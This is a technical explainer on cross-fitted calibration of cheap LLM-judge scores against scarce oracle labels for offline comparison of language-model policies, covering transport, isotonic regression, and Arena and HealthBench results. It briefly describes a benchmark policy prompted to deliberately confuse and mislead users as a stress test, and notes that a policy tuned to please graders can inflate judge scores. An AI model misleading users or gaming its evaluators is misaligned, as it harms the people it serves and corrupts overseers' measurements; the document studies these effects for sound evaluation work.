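# Cross-fitted reward calibration for comparing language-model policies offline

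## Policies, judge scores, oracle labels and logged data

Reward calibration is a statistical method for estimating how well a language-model system performs when only a few of its responses have trustworthy grades. A cheap automatic grader, usually another language model, scores every response. People, or some other expensive and trusted source, grade a small random sample of them. The analyst uses this sample to estimate how automatic scores convert to trusted grades, then applies the conversion to the responses that have only an automatic score. Developers use the result to compare models, prompts or settings before any of them reaches users, which is why this is called *offline* evaluation.

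Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, developed the method most fully for language models. They also supply most of the evidence about it, so readers need to consider who ran each test.

### From a prompt to a policy value

In an invented example, an online shop uses a language model as its support assistant. A customer's message is a prompt, X, and the assistant's reply is a response, A. The assistant's policy, π, is everything that determines how it replies to a message. This includes the underlying model, the system prompt (the standing instructions that the shop places before each conversation), the sampling settings and any tools, such as an order lookup. If the shop rewrites the system prompt but keeps the model, it has a new policy. Language models generate words partly at random, so the same policy can produce different replies to the same message. Formally,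 a policy is therefore a probability distribution π(A | X) over possible replies.

The shop has stored replies from its current assistant, which is the logging policy, π0. A version with rewritten instructions, which no customer has used yet, is a candidate policy, π′.

A small, cheap language model reads each reply and rates it from 0 to 100. This rating is the judge score, S. Every response has one, but its meaning is stable only while the judge and its grading instructions stay the same. The shop also employs support specialists, who read replies carefully and grade them from 0 to 1. Their grade is the oracle label, Y. Here, "oracle" means the measurement that the evaluation aims to estimate, which need not be infallible. According to the documentation of *CJE*, the software that accompanies the paper, the label can be a human rating, an expert review or an observed outcome. In programming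 tasks, it can be whether the code passes its tests. The judge score and the label can use different scales because the final estimate is on the label's scale.

Specialists are slow, so the shop asks them to grade only 100 of 2,000 stored replies. These 100 form the oracle slice, and the shop has to draw them at random. Suppose the specialists graded only replies that had drawn complaints. A judge score of 80 would then seem to indicate poor service, because the slice would leave out the well-received replies that also scored 80. According to the *CJE* documentation, hand-picked cases and voluntary ratings can reverse a comparison without any visible sign. A planned sample can still give some replies a higher chance of selection, provided the analyst knows those chances and corrects for them.

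The shop wants to know the policy value:

V(π) = E[Y under π]

A policy's value is the average label we would get if we endlessly repeated the process of drawing a message from the population, letting the policy reply, and obtaining a label for the reply. This averages over the choice of message, the randomness in the reply, and any randomness the grader adds. The value therefore depends on the population of messages. An assistant tested on December's questions about returns has a value for questions of that sort, and its value for questions about warranties may be quite different.

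If every reply had a label, the shop could average the labels. The mean judge score may not equal that average, even when scores and labels are on a common scale. Calibration uses the oracle slice to fit a function f, the calibrator, that turns a judge score S into an expected label. Its output for one response is the calibrated reward, R = f(S). The function may also use other features of the response, such as its length. Economists use a similar method, called the surrogate index, to predict a later outcome from early ones.

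### Two meanings of offline evaluation

Evaluating a new policy "on logged data" can refer to either of two problems, and the stored responses are used differently in each.

Statisticians call the older problem off-policy evaluation. In its standard form, the shop cannot run the candidate policy π′ and has only stored replies from π0. It can still estimate the candidate's value by taking a weighted mean of the rewards. Each reply's importance weight is π′(A | X) / π0(A | X), so a reply twice as likely under the candidate as under π0 counts double.

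In the other problem the shop can run the candidate, and only trusted grades are scarce. The work then proceeds as follows.

1. From the stored replies of π0, take those with both a judge score and an oracle label, and fit the calibrator f to these pairs (S, Y).
2. Run the candidate on the shared set of prompts and collect its fresh responses.
3. Score the fresh responses with the same judge under the same instructions.
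4. Convert each score and take the average, V̂(π′) = (1/n) Σ f(Sᵢ), where n is the number of fresh responses.

Direct estimation leaves old replies out of the candidate's average. The analyst uses the log only to learn how to convert scores to labels, and needs no probabilities from either model. Since every policy answers the same prompts, the analyst can compare them prompt by prompt, and a hard prompt counts against all of them.

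The *CJE* documentation gives a small synthetic example of the layout. Two versions of a system, production and candidate, each answer the same 20 prompts. A fixed judge model scores all 40 responses, and human raters label ten of the production responses. The candidate has no labels, so its estimate relies entirely on a conversion fitted to the production responses. This estimate of the candidate's mean is sound only if the conversion's error, Y − f, averages zero on the candidate's responses, a condition known as transport.

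A third arrangement combines fresh responses with reweighted old ones. Landesberg and Narayan cover all three and point out that each learns the calibrator from the logging policy and applies it to another policy. The arrangements differ in whether the responses also come from the logging policy. Version 0.11 of Landesberg and Narayan's software evaluates only fresh responses, and its documentation directs anyone who wants to reweight old ones to the frozen 0.3 releases.

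Language models make Direct estimation possible because trying out a policy takes little effort and affects nobody. A hospital has to give patients the doses to see the effects of a new dosing rule, but the shop can have the candidate answer last month's 2,000 messages overnight without showing customers the replies. Trusted grading is harder to get. It takes a specialist's time or, where the label is an outcome such as whether the customer came back, a real customer who received the reply. A fresh response that nobody received cannot have an outcome label, so these labels come only from policies already in use.

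In some cases the shop would have to rely on its logs. The provider may have withdrawn the model behind an old policy. An assistant that issues refunds would issue real ones whenever it runs, unless the shop runs it in a simulation. Even when generating new responses is easy, the estimate covers only the quality of single responses to a fixed set of prompts. Customers may ask a better assistant different things, and only a live trial would detect that change. The *CJE* documentation therefore recommends using the method before an online experiment, not instead of one.

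### Levels, rankings and the choice of oracle

An evaluation can aim to estimate a policy's level, which is its value on the label scale (for example, V(π′) = 0.72), or only to rank the policies. The shop needs a level if its rule is to release nothing below 0.75, or if it wants to compare this quarter's assistant with last year's report. It needs only a ranking to pick the better of two prompts.

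The two claims tolerate different errors. Write b(π) for the average amount by which the calibrated rewards overstate the labels under policy π. Leaving sampling noise aside, the estimated level is V(π) + b(π), so a correct level requires b(π) = 0. The estimated gap between two policies is

[V(π₁) − V(π₂)] + [b(π₁) − b(π₂)].

If the calibrator makes the same error on two policies, the error cancels when they are compared. Suppose the true values are 0.70 and 0.74. If the calibrator overstates both by 0.10, the shop estimates 0.80 and 0.84, which are both wrong but in the right order. If it overstates only the first, by 0.06, the shop estimates 0.76 and 0.74 and picks the worse policy. This could happen if the judge scores one policy's writing style higher than the specialists do. Estimating *how much* better one policy is requires more than getting the order right but less than getting both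 values right, because the two errors must be equal but need not be zero.

All this takes the oracle label as the standard, and the label is itself a stand-in. The shop cares about whether customers get their problems solved at a reasonable cost in time and temper. A specialist who reads a transcript for two minutes records something close to that, but a courteous reply that cites the wrong refund deadline may slip through. Landesberg and Narayan separate the operational oracle Y, which the evaluator actually collects, from an idealised oracle Y*, the verdict that full deliberation would deliver. Their "bridge assumption" equates the two in expectation for every prompt and response:

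E[Y* | X, A] = E[Y | X, A].

They treat the choice of oracle as a matter of governance and subject knowledge, not statistics. The assumption is stronger than needed to evaluate averages. To estimate a policy's average, Y and Y* need only agree on average over that policy's responses. When ranking policies, even a gap between the two is harmless if it is the same size under every policy. More labels make the estimate of the mean specialist grade more precise, but they don't reduce any gap between that grade and the customers' real interests. The gap may also differ between policies, most plausibly where a developer has tuned one of them to please the graders.

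### The Chatbot Arena benchmark

Most of the numbers published about the method come from a single benchmark, which Landesberg and Narayan built on prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people chat with anonymous language models. The site's designers argued in *Chatbot Arena* for an open, live platform that would evaluate models by human preference. The benchmark's oracle labels do not come from the site.

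The experiment began with 5,000 prompts drawn at random from the opening turns of English conversations. Of these, 39 were discarded because the reweighting methods need the probability that each model assigns to a stored response, and those probabilities were missing or failed a consistency check. The remaining 4,961 prompts went to five policies, which use Meta's Llama models.

| Policy | Model | System prompt | Purpose |
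|---|---|---|---|
| base | Llama 3.3 70B | "You are a helpful assistant." | the logging policy, π0 |
| clone | Llama 3.3 70B | same as base | a repeat of base with another random seed |
| premium | Llama 3.1 405B | same as base | effect of a larger model |
| parallel universe prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | asks the model to imagine varying its reply across parallel universes and to give the one best for the user | effect of a changed prompt |
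| unhelpful | Llama 3.3 70B | tells the model to confuse and mislead the user deliberately | stress test |

GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, was the judge and scored all of the nearly 25,000 responses. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 was the oracle and labelled the same responses. Both used the same prompt, which asked for a number from 0 to 100 based on relevance, helpfulness, clarity and completeness, and the authors rescaled these numbers to run from 0 to 1. The judge ran at temperature 0, which makes a model's output as repeatable as possible. GPT-5 did not offer that setting at the time, so the oracle ran at temperature 1. It graded each response only once, and a second grading might have produced a somewhat different label.

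The oracle in this benchmark is another language model, GPT-5, and no person graded the responses. The *CJE* documentation describes the exercise as a model-reference study rather than human validation. An estimator that does well here has recovered the ratings that GPT-5 would have given. Judge and oracle also come from one company and follow the same instructions, so their disagreements may be smaller than, or different in kind from, those between a cheap model and a panel of specialists. At November 2025 prices, labelling 25,000 responses with GPT-5 cost about $55 and scoring them with the judge cost about $3.50, a ratio of roughly 16 to 1. Each GPT-5 label cost about a fifth of a cent, far less than a specialist would charge.

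Since every response has a label, the authors can hide most of the labels from an estimator and compare its estimate with the result from the full set. They tested 13 estimators. Three average over fresh responses, and one of these uses the raw judge scores without calibration, as a baseline. Four reweight responses from the base policy, and six combine fresh and reweighted responses. Several estimators differ only in whether the calibrator also takes response length into account.

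The experiment tested 13 estimators at every combination of five label fractions (5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 percent) and five sample sizes (500, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and about 5,000 prompts). A label fraction of 5 percent provides 25 labelled responses at the smallest sample size and about 250 at the largest. The experiment used 50 random seeds for each combination, for a total of 13 × 5 × 5 × 50 = 16,250 runs. Repeating the runs makes it possible to measure interval coverage, the share of repeated runs whose confidence interval contains the true value.

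The main measure for rankings is pairwise accuracy, the share of policy pairs that an estimator puts in the same order as the oracle labels do. The five policies form ten pairs, which vary considerably in difficulty. Four of them compare the unhelpful policy with one meant to be helpful, and these should be easy for any competent judge to order. Another compares base with clone, which are the same policy run twice, so their true values are equal and any difference in their mean labels is due to chance. For levels, the authors report the typical size of the error and the interval coverage. They exclude the unhelpful policy from both because they designed it to break the transport condition.

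## What calibration changes in a comparison of policies

A calibrator estimates the average oracle label among responses that share a judge score:

f(s) = E[Y | S = s].

The average is over responses from the policy that supplied the labels, here the logging policy π0. If the shop's specialists give an average grade of 0.55 to the replies that the judge scores at 80, then f(80) = 0.55. The individual grades might range from 0.2 to 0.9.

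Calibration differs from correlation. The correlation between S and Y measures how closely they follow a straight line, and it stays the same if every score rises by a constant. A judge that rated every reply 0.2 too high would correlate perfectly with the specialists but give the wrong value for every policy. A weak correlation can also occur with a correct mean. If scores carried no information about labels, f would return the overall average label for every score, which would be exactly right for the average of π0 but wouldn't help distinguish one response from another.

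A calibrated reward can be accurate when averaged over hundreds of responses even though it predicts each one poorly. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, reanalysed a public sample of the Arena benchmark that includes 480 labelled responses from the base policy. Judge scores averaged 0.840 and oracle labels 0.754, with a correlation of only 0.39. The scores' root-mean-square error was 0.230, slightly worse than the 0.227 from giving every response the average label. The best linear rescaling of the scores would remove the 0.086 difference between the means, but the root-mean-square error would still be about 0.21.

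Some decisions depend on the scores of single responses. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied a judge that picks the best of four responses to the same prompt, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 across all responses but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt, largely because some prompts draw high scores and high labels whatever the response. The judge gave equal scores to 67 percent of pairs, and choosing by score captured 21.0 percent of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over random choice. Calibrating on the score alone would not help here, since an increasing calibration function f cannot reorder responses or break ties.

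### Surrogates and the error identity

Landesberg and Narayan take the idea of calibration from the surrogate index of Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2019). An analyst using a surrogate index learns to predict a late outcome from early measurements, using data that contain both. The analyst then predicts the missing late outcomes of an experiment from its early measurements and averages the predictions in each arm. This works only if the relationship between early measurements and late outcomes is the same in both datasets, which the analyst has to assume because the experiment has no late outcomes. In language-model evaluation, the judge score serves as the early measurement, and an evaluator who can buy a few labels for the new policy can test the assumption.

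The assumption can fail through what statisticians call the surrogate paradox, in which a change raises S but lowers Y, even though S and Y are positively correlated. Suppose the shop's current assistant tends to apologise in the same replies in which it explains a problem fully. The judge gives higher scores to replies with apologies, and the specialists give higher grades to replies with full explanations, so scores and grades rise together. A new system prompt then makes the assistant apologise at length in every reply and explain less, which raises the scores but lowers the grades. Landesberg and Narayan note that this can happen even when the correlation is high.

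One way to exclude the paradox is to require that, once the score and the prompt are known, the choice of policy carries no further information about the label. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition of this kind for clinical trials in 1989. Estimating a policy's mean requires less, as a short derivation shows. By definition, V(π′) is the mean of Y under π′, and a difference of means is the mean of the differences. Therefore

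V(π′) − E[f(S) under π′] = E[Y − f(S) under π′].

The left side is the error of the calibrated estimate, ignoring sampling noise. The right side is the mean residual, written δ(π′) from here on. It equals −b(π′), where b(π′) is the overstatement from the previous section. The identity requires no assumptions about the judge, the policy or the shape of f, so it also holds for raw scores, where f(s) = s. The transport condition is δ(π′) = 0.

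Under π0 the mean residual is zero if f is the true conditional mean, because the residuals then average zero at every score. For another policy, write f_π for the true average label at each score under policy π, and keep f for the fitted calibrator. The mean residual then has two parts, both averaged over the scores that π′ receives:

δ(π′) = E[f_π′(S) − f_π0(S)] + E[f_π0(S) − f(S)].

The first term is the difference between the two policies in the average label for the same score. The second is the error from fitting f to a limited number of labels, and it shrinks as the oracle slice grows, provided the slice covers the scores that π′ receives. Extra labels from π0 do not reduce the first term. In the apology example, the shop would still overrate the new assistant even if specialists graded every stored reply.

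The mean residual can also be zero because errors cancel. If the calibrator were 0.1 too high for short replies and 0.1 too low for long ones, the estimated value of a policy that writes both equally often would still be correct. But an estimate for the short replies alone, using the same calibrated rewards, would be 0.1 too high.

Subtracting the identity for one policy from that for another gives the earlier result on shared errors in the new notation:

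true gap − estimated gap = δ(π₁) − δ(π₂).

The synthetic example in the documentation of *CJE* shows how large the difference between two mean residuals must be to matter. The raw scores average 0.832 for the candidate and 0.804 for production, a gap of 0.028. After calibration the values are 0.824 and 0.786, a gap of 0.038. The gap widens because, in this range, the human labels rise faster than the judge scores. The software reports that a net calibration shift, δ(candidate) − δ(production), of −0.0378 would bring the difference to zero. All the labels in the example belong to production, so the data cannot exclude a shift of that size. An evaluator who needs a minimum improvement can set it as a margin, and the software then reports the shift that would reduce the estimated gap to that margin.

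### How an increasing calibrator can reverse an order

Even when higher scores go with higher labels across the whole range, the policy with the higher mean score can still be the worse one. An example with two invented policies uses a calibrator with f(0.60) = 0.50, f(0.80) = 0.55 and f(0.96) = 0.90.

| Policy | Judge scores | Mean score | Calibrated rewards | Mean calibrated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
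| A | always 0.80 | 0.80 | always 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.60 and 0.96, equally often | 0.78 | 0.50 and 0.90, equally often | 0.70 |

A leads B by 0.02 on raw scores but trails it by 0.15 on calibrated rewards. The ranking reverses because the slope of f is uneven. The expected label rises by only 0.05 between scores of 0.60 and 0.80, so A gains little from avoiding the low scores. It rises by 0.35 between 0.80 and 0.96, and half of B's responses receive that gain. A judge like this one gives 0.80 to almost anything passable and gives scores near the top only to replies that the specialists like.

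An increasing calibrator can reverse the order of two policies only if it is curved and the policies' score distributions cross, as they do here, where B has both the worst responses and the best. If the calibrator is a straight line, the average of the converted scores equals the conversion of the average score, so the order stays the same. The order also stays the same when one policy is ahead at every threshold, meaning that it has at least as large a share of responses above 0.5, above 0.6, and so on up the scale. A prompt that makes an assistant more ambitious, with some excellent answers and some failures, might produce such a crossing, while a bigger model that is a little better on everything probably would not.

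The conclusion that B is better also depends on f being accurate for B's responses. Suppose B has learned a style that the judge overrates, so that its responses scored at 0.96 have an average label of 0.60, where f predicts 0.90. B's true value is then (0.50 + 0.60)/2 = 0.55, the same as A's, and its mean residual of −0.15 exactly cancels its estimated lead. If the average label for those responses were below 0.60, A would be the better policy, and the raw scores would have ranked the two correctly.

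Landesberg and Narayan open their paper with a team that compares two configurations, ships the one its judge prefers and finds that users hate it. They attribute this to judges that reward length and elaborate style. Calibrating on the score alone would fix the comparison only if the distortion came from the shape of f. If one configuration is wordier than the other, the same score corresponds to different labels under the two policies, but the calibrator converts it the same way for both.

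### Raw and calibrated scores on Arena

Landesberg and Narayan compared monotone calibration, which uses only the judge score, with raw scores on their Arena benchmark. The figures below are averages over all 25 combinations of sample size and label fraction.

| Measure | Raw judge scores | Monotone calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in a policy's value | 0.083 | 0.022 |
| Policy pairs in the right order | 90.9% | 91.8% |
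| Best policy identified | 79.6% | 84.1% |

The typical error is a root mean square from which the authors subtract the oracle's own sampling noise.

Calibration removed nearly three quarters of the error in levels and hardly changed the order of the policies. Each run compares ten pairs, so a gain of 0.9 percentage points in pairs ordered correctly means one more correct pair in about every eleven runs. The gain in identifying the best policy is larger, at 4.5 points, but that policy already ranked first on raw scores in about four runs out of five.

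The error identity explains how both results can hold. In Sood's sample, the judge overstated the base policy by 0.086, close to the typical raw error of 0.083 across the four policies meant to be helpful. This suggests that the judge overstated all four by a similar amount. Subtracting one constant from every score would then have corrected most of the levels without changing the order of the policies.

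The unhelpful policy shows the opposite pattern, with a large error in its estimated value but no change in the ranking. The calibrator fitted to the base policy overstates the unhelpful policy's value by 0.31, so the estimated gap between the two policies is 0.31 too small. The true gap averaged 0.645 on 20 prompts in Sood's sample for which both policies had labels, so the estimated gap remains well above zero. If two policies were close in value, an error a tenth as large could reverse their order.

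On this benchmark, monotone calibration mostly improves the estimates of each policy's average quality rather than the ranking. With a release threshold of 0.80, the base policy would pass on its mean raw score of 0.840 but fail on its mean label of 0.754. Landesberg and Narayan warn that uncalibrated scores "can invert rankings entirely", and the invented example above shows that a reversal is possible. Their benchmark gives little evidence that reversals are common, at least among its five policies, four of which are closely related and one of which is designed to perform very badly. Most of the ranking gain they report comes from adding response length to the calibrator, which raises pairwise accuracy to 94.4 percent.

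### A replay with physicians' grades

GPT-5 supplied the labels on Arena. The main published check against human grades uses HealthBench, a medical test for language models. UK Government BEIS's *HealthBench*, a software version of the test, has 5,000 realistic healthcare conversations and grading criteria written by medical experts. The *CJE* project used 29,511 records from the part of the test called HealthBench Consensus. Each record pairs one response with one criterion, and physicians had graded whether the response met that criterion.

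The project had two small models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, regrade the records and give a confidence for each grade. It compared the results with the share of records that a strict majority of physicians graded positively. GPT-4o mini was overconfident by 24.5 percentage points and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 13.0. The project then hid 95 percent of the physicians' grades and calibrated each model on the remaining 5 percent. The calibrated estimates came within 1.4 to 2.1 points of the figure from all the physicians' grades.

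This is evidence that calibration can correct levels when people supply the labels, but the project has changed how strongly it presents that evidence. In the documentation for release 0.2.25, it said both judges "converged to the physician ground truth" after calibration on about 1,400 records. The current documentation describes the exercise as one seeded retrospective replay, with no new annotation or repeated random splits. A second draw of the 5 percent might have produced a closer or worse match to the physician labels.

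Five percent of 29,511 is about 1,480 grades. If the records were independent, a plain average of that many yes-or-no grades, without the judge, would have a standard error of at most 1.3 points. Misses of 1.4 and 2.1 points are about what one would expect from the physicians' grades alone. The replay therefore supports the claim that calibration removes a judge's bias, but it cannot show that the judge's scores made the estimate more precise than an average of the labelled slice alone.

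The replay also does not test the comparison of policies. The project applied two judges to one set of responses and drew the labelled records from the same pool whose average it was estimating, so the calibration did not have to carry over from one policy to another. Calibrating the total also does not ensure that either judge is right within a category of criteria, so a good overall average may hide large errors. The two judges differed by up to 73 points on some categories.

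The endpoint depends on the rule for combining physicians' votes. A strict majority rule counts an even split as not met, which makes the judges look more overconfident than they would if a split counted as half. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines where the physicians' disagreements arise and which observable features explain them. A majority vote discards that information before calibration starts.

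### Win rates instead of means

Sood proposes changing the quantity to be estimated. In his view, a judge may be able to tell which of two responses is better without being able to place either on a meaningful scale, and a gap such as 0.81 against 0.86 is hard to interpret in any case. He would estimate how often policy A beats policy B on the same prompt. Let W equal 1 if the oracle prefers A's response, 0 if it prefers B's, and ½ for a tie. The win rate is

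θ(A, B) = E[W].

For each prompt, the judge provides a margin D, either by comparing both responses at once or as the difference between the scores it gave them separately. The analyst uses labelled pairs to learn g(d) = E[W | D = d], the chance that A wins at each margin, and then averages g(D) over all the prompts. Sood suggests a logistic curve for g that is symmetric around zero, so that the two policies' win rates against each other sum to one. The curve he fitted to the Arena sample has a slope of 4.26, so a lead of 0.10 in judge score corresponds to a 60 percent chance of winning.

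Sood bases his case on how the judge used its scale. The judge gave exactly 0.85 to 61.0 percent of the 480 labelled responses and at least 0.85 to 86.3 percent, while the oracle gave at least 0.85 to only 47.9 percent. Sood then compared all 111,400 pairs of these responses that had unequal oracle labels. When the judge's two scores differed, the higher score went to the response with the higher oracle label 73.6 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 82.0 percent when the oracle labels were more than 0.3 apart. Counting each tied judge score as half right lowers the overall figure to 64.1 percent, which implies that about two pairs in five were tied.

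Most of these pairs compare responses to different prompts, so the 73.6 percent partly reflects the judge's ability to tell easy prompts from hard ones. A win rate depends on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, where Landesberg found much weaker agreement. Sood also reports a smaller same-prompt test, on 49 prompts for which both the base policy and another policy had labels.

| Base compared with | Prompts | Judge ties | Judge right | Judge wrong |
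|---|---|---|---|---|
| clone | 14 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| parallel universe prompt | 15 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| unhelpful | 20 | 2 | 18 | 0 |

Sood's headline figure is the judge's 84.6 percent accuracy on the 26 comparisons it did not tie. Eighteen of those 26 involve the policy with instructions to mislead users. The judge was right in four of the other eight. Eight comparisons are too few for a firm conclusion, and two of them compare the base policy with its own copy, where there is no real difference to find. Still, the sample gives no good evidence that the judge can tell which of two policies of similar quality is better. Sood regards the ties as useful information because they occur where the policies are close, but they also mean that most of the close comparisons add almost nothing to the estimate.

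The judge's compressed scale is a strong objection to averaging raw scores, but a weaker one to averaging calibrated rewards. A calibrator replaces a score of 0.85 with the average oracle label of the responses that received 0.85, so it does not assume that equal differences in the judge's score represent equal differences in quality. Averaging the calibrated rewards does make that assumption about the oracle's labels. If a step from 0.5 to 0.6 in the label is worth more or less than a step from 0.8 to 0.9, the mean label is hard to interpret, and a win rate avoids the problem.

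The new target still requires transport. By the same algebra as before, the error of the estimated win rate is the mean of W − g(D) for the pair of policies being compared, and a curve learned from one pair may be wrong for another. Sood accepts this, and also that length and style biases can distort comparisons too. The labels are also harder to collect, because learning g from comparisons within prompts requires the oracle to assess two policies' responses to the same prompt, while a calibrator for mean scores can learn from the logging policy's responses alone.

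A win rate doesn't measure the size of a difference, so a policy that wins 60 percent of the time may win narrowly or by a wide margin. Sood names absolute safety thresholds and cost-benefit calculations as cases where the win rate is the wrong target. If every label equals its calibrated reward for the invented policies A and B, B wins on the half of the prompts where it scores 0.96 and loses on the other half. Its win rate is then 50 percent, even though its mean label is higher by 0.15. If B scored 0.96 on only 45 percent of prompts, it would lose the comparison but still have the higher mean, 0.68 against 0.55.

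Win rates may also fail to produce a ranking. Suppose the oracle ranks three policies in the order A, B, C on one prompt, B, C, A on a second and C, A, B on a third. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two of the three prompts. Sood suggests summarising many pairwise results with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy a single strength and derives every win probability from the strengths. In this example the model would give all three policies the same strength and predict a win rate of 50 percent for each pair, although one policy in each pair actually wins 67 percent of the time.

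## Monotone and two-stage calibration

The examples so far took the calibrator f as given. In practice, the analyst estimates it from a few dozen or a few hundred labelled responses and has to decide how flexible it should be. Landesberg and Narayan use two methods. Monotone calibration uses only the judge score and requires that a higher score never lowers the expected label. Two-stage calibration drops that requirement and can also use features of the response, such as its length.

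### Isotonic regression

Monotone calibration is isotonic regression of the oracle label on the judge score. Among all functions that never decrease, isotonic regression picks the one with the smallest total squared error on the oracle slice:

minimise Σ (Yᵢ − f(Sᵢ))², subject to f(s) ≤ f(t) whenever s < t.

The analyst does not have to choose a formula for the curve or a number of bins. The fit can be nearly flat over one range of scores and steep over another, which suits a judge that gives 0.80 to almost any passable response. The monotonicity requirement keeps the fit from following every random fluctuation in a small sample. Landesberg and Narayan adopt it for stability, and the estimates do not depend on the judge strictly satisfying it.

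The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes the fit. Suppose the shop's specialists have graded six replies.

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Oracle label | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Calibrated reward | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

1. Sort the replies by judge score and read the labels from left to right.
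2. The second label, 0.2, is lower than the first, 0.3. Pool the two into a block and give both their average, 0.25.
3. The third label, 0.5, is above 0.25, so it stands. The fourth, 0.4, is below 0.5, so pool those two at 0.45. Compare the new block with the one on its left: 0.45 is above 0.25, so nothing more has to change.
4. The fifth label, 0.9, stands. The sixth, 0.8, is below it, so pool the two at 0.85, which is above 0.45.

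The algorithm needs to compare each pooled block with the block on its left because pooling can create a new violation. If the third and fourth labels had been 0.3 and 0.1, they would have pooled at 0.20, below the first block's 0.25, and the algorithm would have merged all four replies into one block at 0.225.

Two neighbours whose labels are in the wrong order must share a value in the best fit. Suppose the best fit gave the first two replies, labelled 0.3 and 0.2, different values, with the first lower than the second. If the first value is below 0.3, raising it slightly brings it closer to its label. Otherwise, the second value is above 0.2, and lowering it slightly brings it closer to its label. Either change keeps the two in order and reduces the error, so the fit was not the best. The shared value with the smallest squared error is the average of the two labels.

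The algorithm sets f only at the six labelled scores. For a reply scored 0.75, the ordering requirement only restricts f to between 0.45 and 0.85. Scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, draws a straight line between the neighbouring points and returns 0.65. If many of a candidate policy's scores fall in such a gap, its estimate depends on the interpolation method.

### Why pooling preserves the mean

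The six labels add up to 3.1, and so do the six calibrated rewards. Pooling replaces each label in a block with the block's average, which leaves the block's total unchanged. Since every reply belongs to exactly one block, the overall total and mean also stay the same.

The zero average of the residuals on the slice also follows from minimising the squared error. Adding a constant to a non-decreasing function leaves it non-decreasing, so if the residuals had a non-zero average, shifting the whole fit by that average would reduce the squared error. A least-squares line with an intercept has this property too, but in isotonic regression the residuals also average zero within each block.

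The mean reward matches the mean label exactly only on the replies used to fit f, and it does so however poor the judge is. If labels fell steadily as scores rose, the algorithm would pool all the replies into one block and return their average label for every score, and the means would still match. This match is therefore no evidence that the calibrator works, and a meaningful residual requires an out-of-fold prediction.

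The property also does not carry over to another policy. Suppose a candidate's replies receive scores of 0.4, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, and their calibrated rewards are 0.25, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.85, with a mean of 0.70. If the specialists would have graded those replies 0.2, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7, the true mean is 0.55. The fitting procedure does not rule out this error because it did not use the candidate's labels.

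Pooling also narrows the spread, from 0.2–0.9 for the labels to 0.25–0.85 for the calibrated rewards. Landesberg and Narayan state that isotonic regression never increases the variance of the values it fits. This does no harm to a mean, but it makes calibrated rewards unsuitable for counting extreme cases, such as the share of a shop's replies that are very bad. One of the six replies has a label below 0.25, but none has a calibrated reward below 0.25.

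### Ties, plateaus and flat ends

Replies with the same judge score must receive the same reward, because the score is the only input to f. The algorithm therefore averages the labels at each distinct score before pooling, and weights each average by the number of labels in it.

Weights also let the analyst correct for a sample that deliberately favours some responses. The *CJE* documentation describes an archive that kept 80 percent of positive outcomes and 20 percent of negative ones. Each positive therefore gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and each negative gets 1/0.2 = 5. In a block with four positives and one negative, the plain average is 0.80, but the weighted average is 5/10 = 0.50. Weighted pooling preserves the slice's weighted mean.

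In Sood's public sample from the Arena benchmark, 61 percent of the labelled responses have a judge score of exactly 0.85, so monotone calibration gives them all the same reward. If two policies each have 61 percent of their responses at that score, the estimated gap between them comes entirely from the other 39 percent. If one policy's responses at 0.85 were better than the other's by 0.05 on average, this would add about 0.03 to the true gap without changing the estimate.

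Ties also leave few labels for fitting the rest of the curve. About 14 percent of Sood's sample scores below 0.85. At that rate, a slice of 250 labels would have about 34 below 0.85, and a slice of 25, the smallest in the Arena experiment, would have three or four.

A plateau is a range of scores over which f is constant. Some plateaus occur because the judge's scores carry no information in that range. Others occur because a small sample happened to contain a few labels in the wrong order. In the six-reply example, f assigns the same value to scores of 0.5 and 0.7, although a larger slice might show that a score of 0.7 corresponds to a higher reward. Moving many replies from 0.5 to 0.7 would therefore not raise a candidate's estimated reward.

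The ends of the curve need particular care because the highest-scoring reply has neighbours to pool with on one side only. If we added a seventh reply with a score of 0.95 and a label of 1.0, it would fit the monotone order and form its own block. Every future reply scored 0.95 would then get a reward of 1.0 because of a single label. If the specialist had given that reply 0.85 instead, they would all get 0.85. The curve is flat outside the range of labelled scores, so further increases or decreases in score there don't change the reward.

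### The two-stage method

Two-stage calibration replaces the judge score with an index that combines the score and any covariates, and then applies isotonic regression to the index.

1. Fit a smooth function g(S, X) that predicts the label from the judge score S and the covariates X, which here stands for measured features such as response length. Landesberg and Narayan use splines, curves built from short polynomial pieces that join smoothly. They estimate the coefficients by ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients so that the curve bends only where the labels clearly support it.
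2. Convert each index value to its rank among the labelled responses, on a scale from 0 to 1: U = ECDF(g(S, X)). The ECDF, or empirical cumulative distribution function, returns the share of labelled responses with an index no higher than a given value.
3. Run isotonic regression of the labels on the ranks to obtain a non-decreasing function h. The calibrated reward is R = h(U).

Isotonic regression depends only on the order of its inputs, so the ranking step does not alter the fit on the labelled responses, but it does affect the rewards of new ones. A new response with an index far above any in the slice gets a rank of 1, so its reward cannot exceed the largest fitted value, however the spline extrapolates.

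The last stage therefore uses only the order of the index values, so an index that was 0.1 too high throughout would give the same calibrated rewards. Because pooling comes last, the mean calibrated reward on the fitted slice again equals the mean label. Landesberg and Narayan point out that this holds whatever method produces the index, so an analyst could use random forests or gradient boosting instead of splines. But a very flexible first stage can memorise the slice. If the index sorts the responses in exactly the order of their labels, isotonic regression has nothing to pool and reproduces every label. The fit then looks perfect but may be worthless for new responses.

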